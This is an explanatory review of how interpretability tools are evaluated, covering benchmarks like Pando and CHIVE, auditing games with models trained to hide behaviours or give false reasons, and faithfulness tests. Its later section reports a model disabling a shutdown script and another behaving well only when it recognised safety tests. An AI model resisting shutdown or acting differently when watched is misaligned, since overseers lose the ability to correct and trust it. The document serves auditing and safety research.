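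People with raw logs were more confident than DiLLS users, even though they failed half their tasks and DiLLS users failed one in ten. The agents rarely crashed or made syntax errors. More often, they produced work that looked finished but contained a questionable assumption, which a confident user has little reason to look for.

### A protocol for an agent-based test

The health researcher can use these results to plan her own test of whether an explanation helps an agent detect a fault like the asthma artefact in the discharge model. The following procedure combines the safeguards above, although nobody has tested it as a whole.

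1. Train several hundred readmission models and plant a fault in some of them, as for a SimEvals screening, but use a diagnosis other than asthma. The asthma case is famous, so a language model may recognise it from its training data without using the explanation.

2. Give every agent the same records, predictions, documents, time and ability to run the model. One condition adds nothing. Another adds the explanation, and a third adds a placebo, which is an explanation in the same format taken from a different model. Keep the rest of the prompt identical, including the agent's role and any advice on how to work.

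3. Ask for an answer that a program can mark, such as the probability that the model has a fault and the diagnosis it affects. Score false alarms as well as missed faults. If the task requires a written report, use a judge that does not know the condition, and have people mark some of the reports too.

4. Have the agent examine every model in every condition. Suppose the explanation corrects the verdict on a share b of the models and spoils it on a share c. The number of models needed for 80% power at the 5% level is about

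   n = [1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)².

If b is 10% and c is 5%, the gain is five points and n is about 470. Five or more runs per model and condition would reduce random variation, but they cannot replace additional models, because runs on the same model tend to fail in the same way.

5. Before the main test, check the explanation against the model on real records. If it contains an equation, compare the equation's output with the model's predictions. Search the text for anything that gives away an answer.

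6. If anyone uses the results to improve the explanation, repeat the test on models and faults that played no part in the improvement. An agent that does the improving should not have access to them.

7. Shuffle the outcomes in some of the training data, so that the resulting models contain no real relationships, and count how often the agent still reports a finding. An explanation that makes the agent more likely to report one has made it more credulous.

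8. Repeat the test with agents from at least two developers, including the one the researcher plans to use, and report each result separately. An average could hide the fact that only the weaker agents benefit. If people will also read the explanation, test it on them as well.

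## Testing explanations of language models by prediction and auditing

Suppose the vendor replaces the discharge model with a language model that reads a patient's discharge note and predicts whether the patient will return. The health researcher still needs to know whether asthma lowers the predicted risk, but the new model has no asthma input with a curve she could inspect. A note may mention the diagnosis three times, or only imply it through a list of inhalers. However, she can now ask the model to explain its predictions.

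Researchers test explanations of language models with two main tasks. In a prediction task, the analyst predicts the model's answer to a new or edited input, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment with smaller models. In an auditing task, often called an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and another team or an AI agent has to identify it. The right answer is known because the first team planted the behaviour. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

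### Why the baseline has to include questions

Both tasks can make a white-box tool look better than it is. Suppose an auditor with a sparse autoencoder discovers that a model marks asthma patients as low-risk, while an auditor who sees only the model's answers does not. If the model would have given asthma as its reason when asked, the second auditor could have found this without the tool by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder, and they built a benchmark to control for it.

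Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input describes a case with ten named fields, such as the brand, colour and horsepower of a car that someone might buy. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. In one scenario, a model might break a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. They kept a model only if it followed its rule in more than 95% of validation cases.

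A third of the models also learned to give a truthful reason after each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason, based on fields that the rule does not use. The rest learned to answer without giving a reason. Each group had 240 models, spread evenly over three scenarios and four rule lengths.

An AI agent, GPT-5.1, then had to work out each model's rule and write it down. It saw the model's answers to ten random cases and, in most conditions, the output of one interpretability tool for the same cases. A second model, GPT-4.1, applied the written rule to the remaining 90 cases, and the score is the share of those cases on which the predicted answer matched the model's. One condition replaced the tool with a simple prompt to represent questioning. The researchers gave the model its own answer followed by "because" and let it continue for ten tokens (a token is a word or part of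 one).

### How much a look inside could add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what a tool can contribute. Let D be the ten cases with their answers, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the stated information. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

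The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the tool's output adds about the answer beyond the other evidence. Suppose a predictor gives "yes" a 60% chance, then revises this to 70% after receiving the tool's output. Accuracy cannot rise by more than the average size of such revisions, and Pinsker's inequality limits that average to the square root of half the conditional mutual information.

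If the model's explanation gives the complete rule, V and X already determine Y, so a tool adds no information and cannot improve the prediction. The same is true if the analyst can run the model on X. Pando allows only ten answers, so tools can still help, but they help less as the number of answers grows. For models that gave false reasons or none, the best tool added about 10 points of accuracy with three answers and about 4 or 5 with ten.

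The limit is too loose to help much in planning a test unless the information is close to zero. Even 0.01 bits (0.0069 nats, the unit the formula uses) allows a gain of √0.0035, or nearly 6 percentage points. The limit also applies only to the best possible predictor, so a real agent may gain more than the limit from a tool.

### What helped in Pando, and why

The agents tried four main kinds of tool. Gradient methods estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if each field's representation changed slightly. RelP (relevance patching) refines these methods by using different rules to pass a score backwards through the network. The logit lens translates activity in the middle of the network into the words it would produce if processing stopped there. Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another as the network computes its answer. In the SAE condition,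 the agents received a list of the most relevant features with their labels.

| What the agent had besides ten answers | No reasons given | Truthful reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's reply to "because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
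| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| No language model: vote among decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Each average has a margin of error of about two points at the 90% level. The middle column shows the confounder's effect. RelP seems to raise the average by 6.4 points compared with an agent that had only the ten answers, but letting the model finish the sentence raised it by 8.8. When the model gave false reasons, asking the same question slightly lowered the average.

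No condition in this comparison combined the model's reasons with a tool, so the results can't show whether RelP would still help an agent that had already asked the model for its reasons. Ten tokens also allow very little questioning. An auditor who asked more might learn more, or might notice that a false reason does not fit the model's answers.

The last row of the table makes the gradient results less impressive. It shows the results of a program that looks for decision trees that fit the ten answers and takes a majority vote among them. The program has no access to the model's internals, but it is given the fact that the rule is a decision tree. It did about as well as the plain gradient method, and for models with false reasons it came within 0.2 points of RelP. The ten answers therefore contained information that GPT-5.1 did not fully use, and the gradient methods may have helped partly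 by making up for this.

RelP helped much more with identifying which fields a rule uses. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named. For models without reasons, F1 was 78% with RelP and 62% without any tool. The difference was larger for rules with three or four fields. With four fields, F1 was 57% with RelP and 34% without any tool, although the agents' predictions for those rules were hardly better than guessing, whichever tool they used. This is possible because an agent can know that a rule depends on horsepower without knowing the threshold. The researcher mainly wants to know whether the model uses asthma at all, so the F1 results are more relevant to her question than the accuracy figures.

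To find out why the other tools failed, the team took the scores that each tool gave to five fields in the 80 car-buying models of one type and split the variation by source. For RelP, 56% of the variation depended on whether the rule used the field, and only 3% on which field it was. For the logit lens, 47% depended on which field it was and 2% on whether the rule used it. A field such as colour could get a high logit-lens score in every model simply because the network represents colour strongly. SAE scores were no better than chance at separating the fields a rule used from those it ignored.

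This is a harsh test for the SAEs. They came from a public collection made for the original Gemma model, before these rules were planted, so their training included no examples of the new computation. The analysis also relied on finding a field's name in a feature's written label, so it would have missed a useful feature with a poor label.

Zhong and colleagues then gave a coding agent, Claude Code, about 25 hours and $600 to find something better. It tried 78 variants and discarded more than 45, including ones based on SAE features and attention weights. The best variant beat RelP by one to two points in accuracy, mostly within the margin of error, and still depended on RelP's scores.

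### Natural behaviours, tested by editing the prompt

A checklist over ten labelled fields is an unusual thing for a language model to learn. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead studied mistakes and quirks that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviours in a model's responses to real users' prompts and runs experiments to trace their causes.

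One of these prompts contained a short animation program with a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers, max and min. It multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B's explanation incorrectly gave the range as 2 to 9.

CHIVE sampled 30 responses to the prompt. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, read them, flagged the error and wrote a yes-or-no question to detect it. By that test, 26 of the 30 responses contained the error. The investigator then edited the prompt and had Gemma respond 30 times to each version, while another language model counted the errors. When the investigator renamed the two parameters to "a" and "b", only one of the 30 responses contained the error. Other neutral names, such as "multiplier" and "offset", also suppressed it, but "upper" and "lower" brought it back. Gemma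 had evidently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

Each experiment then becomes a test question. A predictor agent sees the original prompt, Gemma's response and a claim, such as that renaming max and min to a and b would change the error rate by at least 30 percentage points. It then estimates the probability that the claim is true. The team used claims as true examples only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false examples only if it was at most 15. The false examples are plausible because they involve edits that the investigator had thought promising enough to try.

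Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor use one of three tools up to five times. Each tool reads a model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes a text. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second, the SAE, listed the features active at chosen words, with their labels. The third was a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models trained together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description.

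The table shows how well three predictors separated true from false among 1,294 claims about Gemma. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

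No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also did not help on a second model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers varied the number of tool uses and the number of words examined, and had another AI model try to improve the prompts overnight, but none of this produced a gain. This null result is more convincing than most because the test was large and several of the researchers had helped develop the oracles and the NLA, so they had no obvious reason to want those tools to fail.

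The tools changed the predictor's verdict on roughly a tenth of the claims. With the NLA, it more often predicted that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

This is partly because the descriptions rarely connected a cause to its effect. Among 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, the NLA explicitly stated the link for only three. Many descriptions contained vaguer clues in favour of a claim, and these were more common for true claims (47%) than for false ones (30%). But most of the information in these clues was already available to the predictor from the prompt, and adding them to its predictions raised the score by 0.001.

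Some clues were misleading. In one conversation, a user asked what goals video streamers set but did not name a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor therefore attributed the lookup to Gemma's memory of a celebrity and predicted that changing the default would not matter, but the change removed the behaviour. Without the tool, the predictor had slightly favoured the correct answer.

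The same experiments were more useful as training data. When the team trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model on tens of thousands of such claims about the models' own behaviour, both judged new claims about as well as Opus 4.8. A different model trained on the same claims did just as well, so the models had no advantage in judging claims about themselves.

### The objection that one could just run the edit

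An analyst with access to Gemma could find out whether the parameter names matter by renaming them and running the model again, so she would not need a tool. Success on this test therefore has no direct value, as Karvonen and colleagues accept.

They reply that any test of this kind has the same limitation. Analysts most need interpretability tools for questions they can't answer any other way, such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested but did not mention it. Nobody can score a tool on those questions, because the answers are unknown. The best available substitute is a set of questions of a similar form whose answers an experiment can reveal. If a tool fails on these, analysts have less reason to trust it on questions where they can't check its answers.

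The reply is sound to the extent that the questions are alike. CHIVE's questions are about which part of a prompt caused a behaviour, while an auditor may want to know what a model has inferred about its situation. An NLA could report such inferences well and still be poor at identifying causes. Karvonen and colleagues point out that many of their claims depend on how the model interpreted something ambiguous, which narrows the difference but does not remove it.

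A defender of the tools could also argue that they are meant to suggest explanations, which the analyst then tests by other means. Movva and colleagues found that SAEs do this well on text data. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the NLA had suggested anything hard to think of, using four published cases in which it had helped to explain a behaviour. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in Russian. The team described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for their five best guesses at the cause. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time in every case.

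There are only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which could have influenced what they included. But an analyst can collect such guesses in a minute, so any tool promoted as a way to generate hypotheses should have to produce better ones.

### Planted behaviours, where tools did help

The tools have done better in auditing games. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran the same year, in which some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to find it. Nanda and colleagues count the extraction of a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a benchmark, AuditBench, in which AI agents investigate models with hidden behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues cite both the game and AuditBench as evidence that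 tools like theirs gave auditors a clear advantage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that agents with an NLA beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

The same type of tool helped in one setting and failed in another, probably because narrow training leaves traces. If developers train a model to keep a word secret, the word may be active inside the network even when nobody has mentioned it. An auditor can succeed by listing the concepts that are active just before the model replies and picking out those that appear nowhere in the conversation. This strategy would not have helped with randomNum, because the two words that caused Gemma's error were visible in the text. The hard part was recognizing that they mattered more than the words around them.

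AuditBench also reports a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that an agent given informative tool output does not always reach the right conclusion. In the small toxicity audit by Guo and colleagues, the agent similarly did not fully use the SAE features it received.

### How the training method changes the verdict on a tool

If traces of training can help a tool, the result of an audit may depend on how the model was made. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined this in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They propose that a model organism should show its planted behaviour reliably, keep the original model's general abilities, and produce text and internal activity that look normal. Most earlier studies had measured little besides the planted behaviour.

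They first returned to Pando and tested 80 of the released models that had learned to answer without giving reasons. These models kept 86% of the original Gemma's conversation score, and their step-by-step reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. In one example, a released model asked to explain its decision produced nothing. Wang and colleagues then retrained the models on the same rules with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one response to another instead of copying a target response. The retrained models recovered much of what the others had lost, and one of them gave a reason when asked.

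This weakens the comparison in the first column of Pando's table. A model damaged by training may be unable to answer questions that an ordinary model could, so the 1.4-point gain from questioning probably underestimates the gain for more natural models. The logit lens also tended to improve more on models whose general abilities had recovered more. Across 19 models from another collection, the Model Organism Lottery, it worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Training can therefore bias a test in either direction, by leaving traces that make the behaviour easy to find or by doing damage that obscures it.

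Wang and colleagues also built models with planted medical biases, which resemble the researcher's problem more closely than car purchases do. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, aggressive treatment in young patients, or low doses in Asian patients. An AI auditor received ten of a model's biased answers and had 15 turns to investigate. Questioning the model and reading its reasoning took one turn, and using an interpretability tool took two. Another language model scored the auditor's report from 1 to 5.

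The team audited 163 models three times each. All three tools they tried improved the reports on racial bias: an SAE, a method similar to the logit lens, and honesty steering, which adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's activity while it writes. On age bias, honesty steering lowered the average mark by 0.21. When the auditor had no tools, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model mentioned the bias in its own reasoning. An analyst who reads that reasoning has a good chance of finding a bias the model mentions, but needs other methods to find one it doesn't.

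The paper concludes that a model's scores for ability and naturalness predict how easily an auditor will find its bias, but the evidence is mixed. Among models with the racial bias, tool outputs were more revealing for those with better medical knowledge (0.49). Among models with the gender bias, they were less revealing for those with better conversation (−0.40). The training method clearly matters, but an evaluator cannot yet use these scores to judge whether a particular result is too favourable to a tool or too harsh.

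### Why the studies disagree

The difference between planted and natural behaviours explains only part of the disagreement, because Pando's rules were planted and the SAEs still failed. In both Pando and CHIVE, the cause of every decision is visible in the prompt. Pando's prompts include all ten fields, and the agent has to work out which ones affect the decision. In the auditing games where tools succeeded, the important content was often absent from the prompt. Tools that list what is active inside a model seem better suited to spotting such content than to ranking causes already in the prompt. No experiment has tested this directly by varying only whether the cause is visible.

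The baselines also differ. In CHIVE, the baseline is a strong language model that reads the whole prompt and response. It scores 0.81, partly because of its background knowledge about how models behave. Developers of auditing games usually train their models to conceal the behaviour, which makes questioning a weaker baseline and leaves more room for a tool to improve on it. Both choices are legitimate, but the average gain on models trained to conceal a behaviour should not be used to predict the gain on ordinary models.

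Finally, the tools had different kinds of access to the model. Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations. They excluded steering and other interventions because changing the model's activity comes close to running the edit, which would reveal the answer. Gradients fall between reading and intervening because they estimate how the output would respond to a small change. Gradient-based methods were the only ones that consistently helped in Pando, but CHIVE did not include any, so whether they would help with natural behaviours is an open question.

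The test bans interventions, but an analyst doesn't have to follow that rule in ordinary work. The researcher could begin by asking the language model for its reasons on a few dozen notes. She could then delete every reference to asthma, including mentions of inhalers, and run the model on the notes again. Gradient scores might help her find words she missed. An SAE or NLA would become worth the effort if she suspected the model was using something the notes do not mention, such as a guess about which hospital wrote them.

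### How two laboratories changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to Nanda and colleagues, the team judged its progress mainly by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct a model's activity with few active features. This measure improved, but nobody could say how low the error needed to be, or what a lower error would allow people to do.

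When the team tested SAEs on particular tasks, classifiers built on SAE features generally did not hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of data. The team had expected them to, because their workings were easier to understand. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a model. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but if an analyst already knows what she wants to study, they recommend collecting examples of it instead. The team gave SAEs lower priority and now aims to measure its work by proxy tasks with a clear score.

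It also tries simple methods first. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like resistance to human control. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they saw no need for more elaborate methods.

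But their main example of success required internal access. Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in its existing safety tests, apparently because the model had become good at recognising them. When researchers there used steering to subtract the internal signal associated with being tested, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did not do better. The result depended on changing the model's internal activity, which CHIVE's rules would not have allowed.

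Nanda and colleagues acknowledge two dangers in relying on proxy tasks. Researchers can get better at the task without getting closer to the goal, for instance by building a lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it is about to lie. A focus on measurable results may also discourage open-ended research that would have led to a larger discovery, and Nanda's team is divided on how much of that research to do. The team also considers planted behaviours too artificial to be a dependable setting in general, but still regards auditing games as a good use for SAEs.

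Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim used to be to explain completely how neural networks work, building up from interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to research that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted actions, such as recent attacks by AI systems on real computers. It still does some basic research.

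One of Lindsey's reasons is that the baseline methods, asking a model for its reasons or reading its reasoning, may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If this continues, tools that examine a model's internals will have more room to improve on the baseline, though they may not do so. Lindsey lists evaluating such tools among the work that has become more urgent.

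## Checking whether a helpful explanation is true of the model

An explanation can improve an analysis without being true of the model. Heatmaps that highlighted random words helped people spot deceptive reviews, and data scientists judged scrambled plots as reasonable as real ones. If the health researcher writes in her paper that the discharge model lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma, readers will take this as fact about the model, so she needs evidence for it.

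Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of whether an explanation is faithful to a model should not involve human judgement, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject comparing the explanation with reasons people have written down, since the model may have reached its prediction for a bad reason. Researchers instead work out what the model should do if the explanation is true, then run the model to check.

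### Deleting the inputs an explanation ranks highest

If an explanation names the most important inputs correctly, deleting them should change the prediction a lot. An evaluator deletes an input by replacing it with the population average. The man discussed earlier had a predicted risk of 31%, which the model based on his previous admissions and his chemotherapy. Suppose the model predicts 13% without the admissions, 19% without the chemotherapy and 9% without either, and that deleting his age and heart failure makes no difference.

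SHAP ranks admissions first and chemotherapy second. The vendor's written summary named heart failure and age. The evaluator deletes the inputs one after another in each order, leaving the ones that the summary did not mention until last:

| Order of deletion | One deleted | Two | Three | Four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP: admissions, chemotherapy, age, heart failure | 13% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
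| Summary: heart failure, age, admissions, chemotherapy | 31% | 31% | 13% | 9% | 21% |

The average is the deletion score, and a lower score is better when the explanation is for a high prediction. Two related measures treat the top inputs as a group. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction moves when the evaluator deletes them all, and sufficiency is how far it moves when the evaluator keeps only them. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The top two inputs from SHAP have a comprehensiveness of 22 points and a sufficiency of 0, while the two from the summary have a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 22.

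This kind of test can miss inputs when either one alone has the same effect as both. Suppose the model subtracts 7 percentage points from a patient's risk if the record contains an asthma diagnosis, an inhaler, or both. For a patient with both, deleting either one leaves the prediction at 8%, and deleting both raises it to 15%. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that deletion tests assume each input contributes independently of the others. A researcher who relied on that assumption here would conclude that the model ignores asthma. A test that counts only decreases in the prediction would miss asthma even if it deleted both inputs, because the prediction rises.

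The result also depends on what replaces a deleted input. Filling in the average may create a combination of values that no patient could have, and the test favours explanation methods that use the same replacement in their own calculations. In a variant called ROAR, the evaluator retrains the model after each deletion so that the inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. But this tests a different model, which may rely on other inputs. If the number of drugs closely follows the number of admissions, a model retrained without admissions can recover most of its accuracy from the drug count. Admissions would then seem to have hardly mattered to the original model, even if that model used nothing else.

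Finally, deletion checks which inputs matter but not how the model uses them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two heatmaps of the same dog photograph that look almost the same, although one explains why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a transverse flute.

### Comparing with an untrained network

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that methods for explaining neural networks often produce the same kind of false result. They collect earlier findings in which researchers got explanations that looked sound from networks with random weights, which had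 learned nothing. Heatmaps still highlighted sensible parts of an image, and sparse autoencoders found features that seemed to represent concepts.

This happens because the input has its own structure. A photograph of a dog has edges whatever the network does with it, and a heatmap that traces them looks like an explanation of why the network recognised a dog.

Méloux and colleagues propose a statistical test. The analyst applies the explanation method to the real network and gives the result a score, T, such as its accuracy or the outcome of a deletion test. She then does the same with B randomised copies of the network and calculates

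p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 randomised copies reaches the real network's score, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If one does, p is 2/21, or 0.095, and she can't rule out at the 5% level that her explanation would have appeared without any training. The test can be quick, because some ways of randomising a network take no longer than running it once.

They tried the test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Researchers often take a probe's success as a sign that the network has learned that information. In the first experiment, the probes used the activity of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes trained on 100 copies of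 BERT with random weights. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a network's representations of their names. Probes explained about 45% of the variation using only the input word representations, and still explained about 38% after those representations had passed through random layers. The final layers of the trained network did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added something, but a comparison with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

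The paper states that no false findings of this kind can remain when the copies are fully random. This claim is too strong, since a test at the 5% level lets through up to one in twenty. Passing the test also shows only that the explanation depends on what the network learned. A heatmap could change completely when the weights change and still highlight the wrong part of the image.

Méloux and colleagues argue that many of these failures occur because the evidence often fits several incompatible explanations equally well. In their smallest example, two internal parts of a model both copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. An explanation that uses only the first part predicts every output correctly, and so does one that uses only the second. The two explanations are equally simple, so the analyst can't choose between them by simplicity and has to intervene on the model.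 If she switches the first part on while the input is off, the output comes on, which an explanation based on the second part alone can't account for.

The asthma diagnosis and the inhaler pose the same problem if every patient in the data has both or neither. The researcher can settle it by running the model on a made-up patient who has an inhaler but no diagnosis. If she can't, Méloux and colleagues would have her report all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

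Applying a second method is a quick way to discover such ambiguity. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* reports that most studies in its field use one method and describe only isolated successes. In its own benchmark, on models that predict where certain proteins attach to DNA, different methods often gave contradictory explanations. A contradiction does not always mean one method is wrong, because the two may answer different questions, as the two versions of SHAP do when inputs are correlated.

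### Predicting the model's other outputs

A true explanation should also help someone predict what the model will do with a changed input. If an explanation attributes a 7-point drop in predicted risk to asthma, a reader who sees 8% for a patient with asthma should predict about 15% for the same patient without it. If the reader applies the explanation correctly and the predictions are still wrong, the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important.

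Success is weaker evidence, because a reader can predict a model's outputs well using a rule the model does not follow. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them after accounting for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and it may use age and criminal history in a way that the simple model could only approximate by adding race. If so, the rule "this person is Black, so the score is high" could predict the scores fairly well even though COMPAS does not follow it. Rudin would call such rules summaries of a model's predictions instead of explanations.

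### Whether faithful heatmaps help people

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether people learn more about a model from explanations that score well on a deletion test. They recruited 1,150 online participants for three tasks, each involving two kinds of image.

In the first task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants could do well only by noticing this. In the second, the model sorted leaves into two plant families whose shapes are too similar for a beginner to tell apart, so participants had to discover the model's strategy. The purpose of the third was to understand the mistakes of a standard image classifier that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. In the first and third tasks, the model had misclassified half of the images, so participants who simply named the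 right animal would do no better than chance.

Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images, and did this three times. Some saw a heatmap with each image they studied. Nobody saw heatmaps for the test images, so the heatmaps could not reveal the answers. Each group of about 30 people saw only one kind of heatmap or none. One group saw a placebo, a map unrelated to the model that showed which parts of the image naturally catch the eye.

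The team compared six methods:

- Saliency measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel.
- Gradient × Input multiplies this sensitivity by the pixel's value.
- Integrated Gradients averages the sensitivity along a path from a blank image to the real one.
- SmoothGrad averages it over many noisy copies of the image.
- Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from one of the network's late layers.
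- Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the output changes.

The score, which Colin and colleagues call utility, is participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no heatmap, averaged over the three rounds. A score of 1 means no benefit. An asterisk marks a significant improvement.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
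| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last round of the first task, people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84% of the model's outputs, compared with 63% for people without a heatmap. In the fox task, no method helped. The best method also varied by task. Saliency was among the worst in the dog task and among the best in the leaf task, and only SmoothGrad gave a significant benefit in both.

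Colin and colleagues then gave each method a deletion score for each task. Methods with better scores did not help people more, and some of the least useful methods for the dogs and leaves had some of the best scores. The heatmaps for the foxes were no less faithful than the others by this measure, so a lack of faithfulness can't explain why they didn't help.

The paper goes further and suggests that too much attention to faithfulness may make explanations less useful. The evidence for this is thin because each task compares only six methods, and a correlation across six points must exceed 0.81 in size to be significant. The study also used only one measure of faithfulness, which has the weaknesses described above. The safer conclusion is that a developer can't choose a method by its deletion score and expect it to help people.

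The team looked for other reasons why heatmaps failed with the foxes. Simpler heatmaps, judged by how small a file they compress to, helped people more with the dogs but not clearly with the leaves. A better predictor was how much the highlighted parts of the two kinds of image resembled each other. If a heatmap highlights snow behind a husky, the viewer can see what matters. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer knows where to look but not whether the model responds to the ears' width, colour or shape. This fits Rudin's example of the husky and the flute. But the team thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and heatmaps failed on only one of the three tasks, so it needs testing on new tasks.

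### Language models' explanations of themselves

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more encouraging conclusion about the reasons language models give for their answers. It calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs.

They took seven public datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, staff who leave their jobs, and moral dilemmas about driverless cars. They turned each record into a short description with a yes-or-no question, for example whether a patient has heart disease. A model answered and explained its answer. Five language models then each predicted that model's answer for a second record, first without the explanation and then with it, and the team averaged their results. For most datasets the second record was also a real one, and differed from the first in at most two respects.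 The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it, the gain is 0.07/0.25, or 28%.

The team tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of records. Explanations improved predictions for every model, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11% to 36.5%. Very small models gave less helpful explanations, but above a modest size there was no clear trend between size and helpfulness.

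A model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly, so the team had two of the models answer the questions many times to find the highest possible gain. This was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B, compared with measured gains of 36% and 35%. Most of the shortfall therefore had causes other than randomness in the answers.

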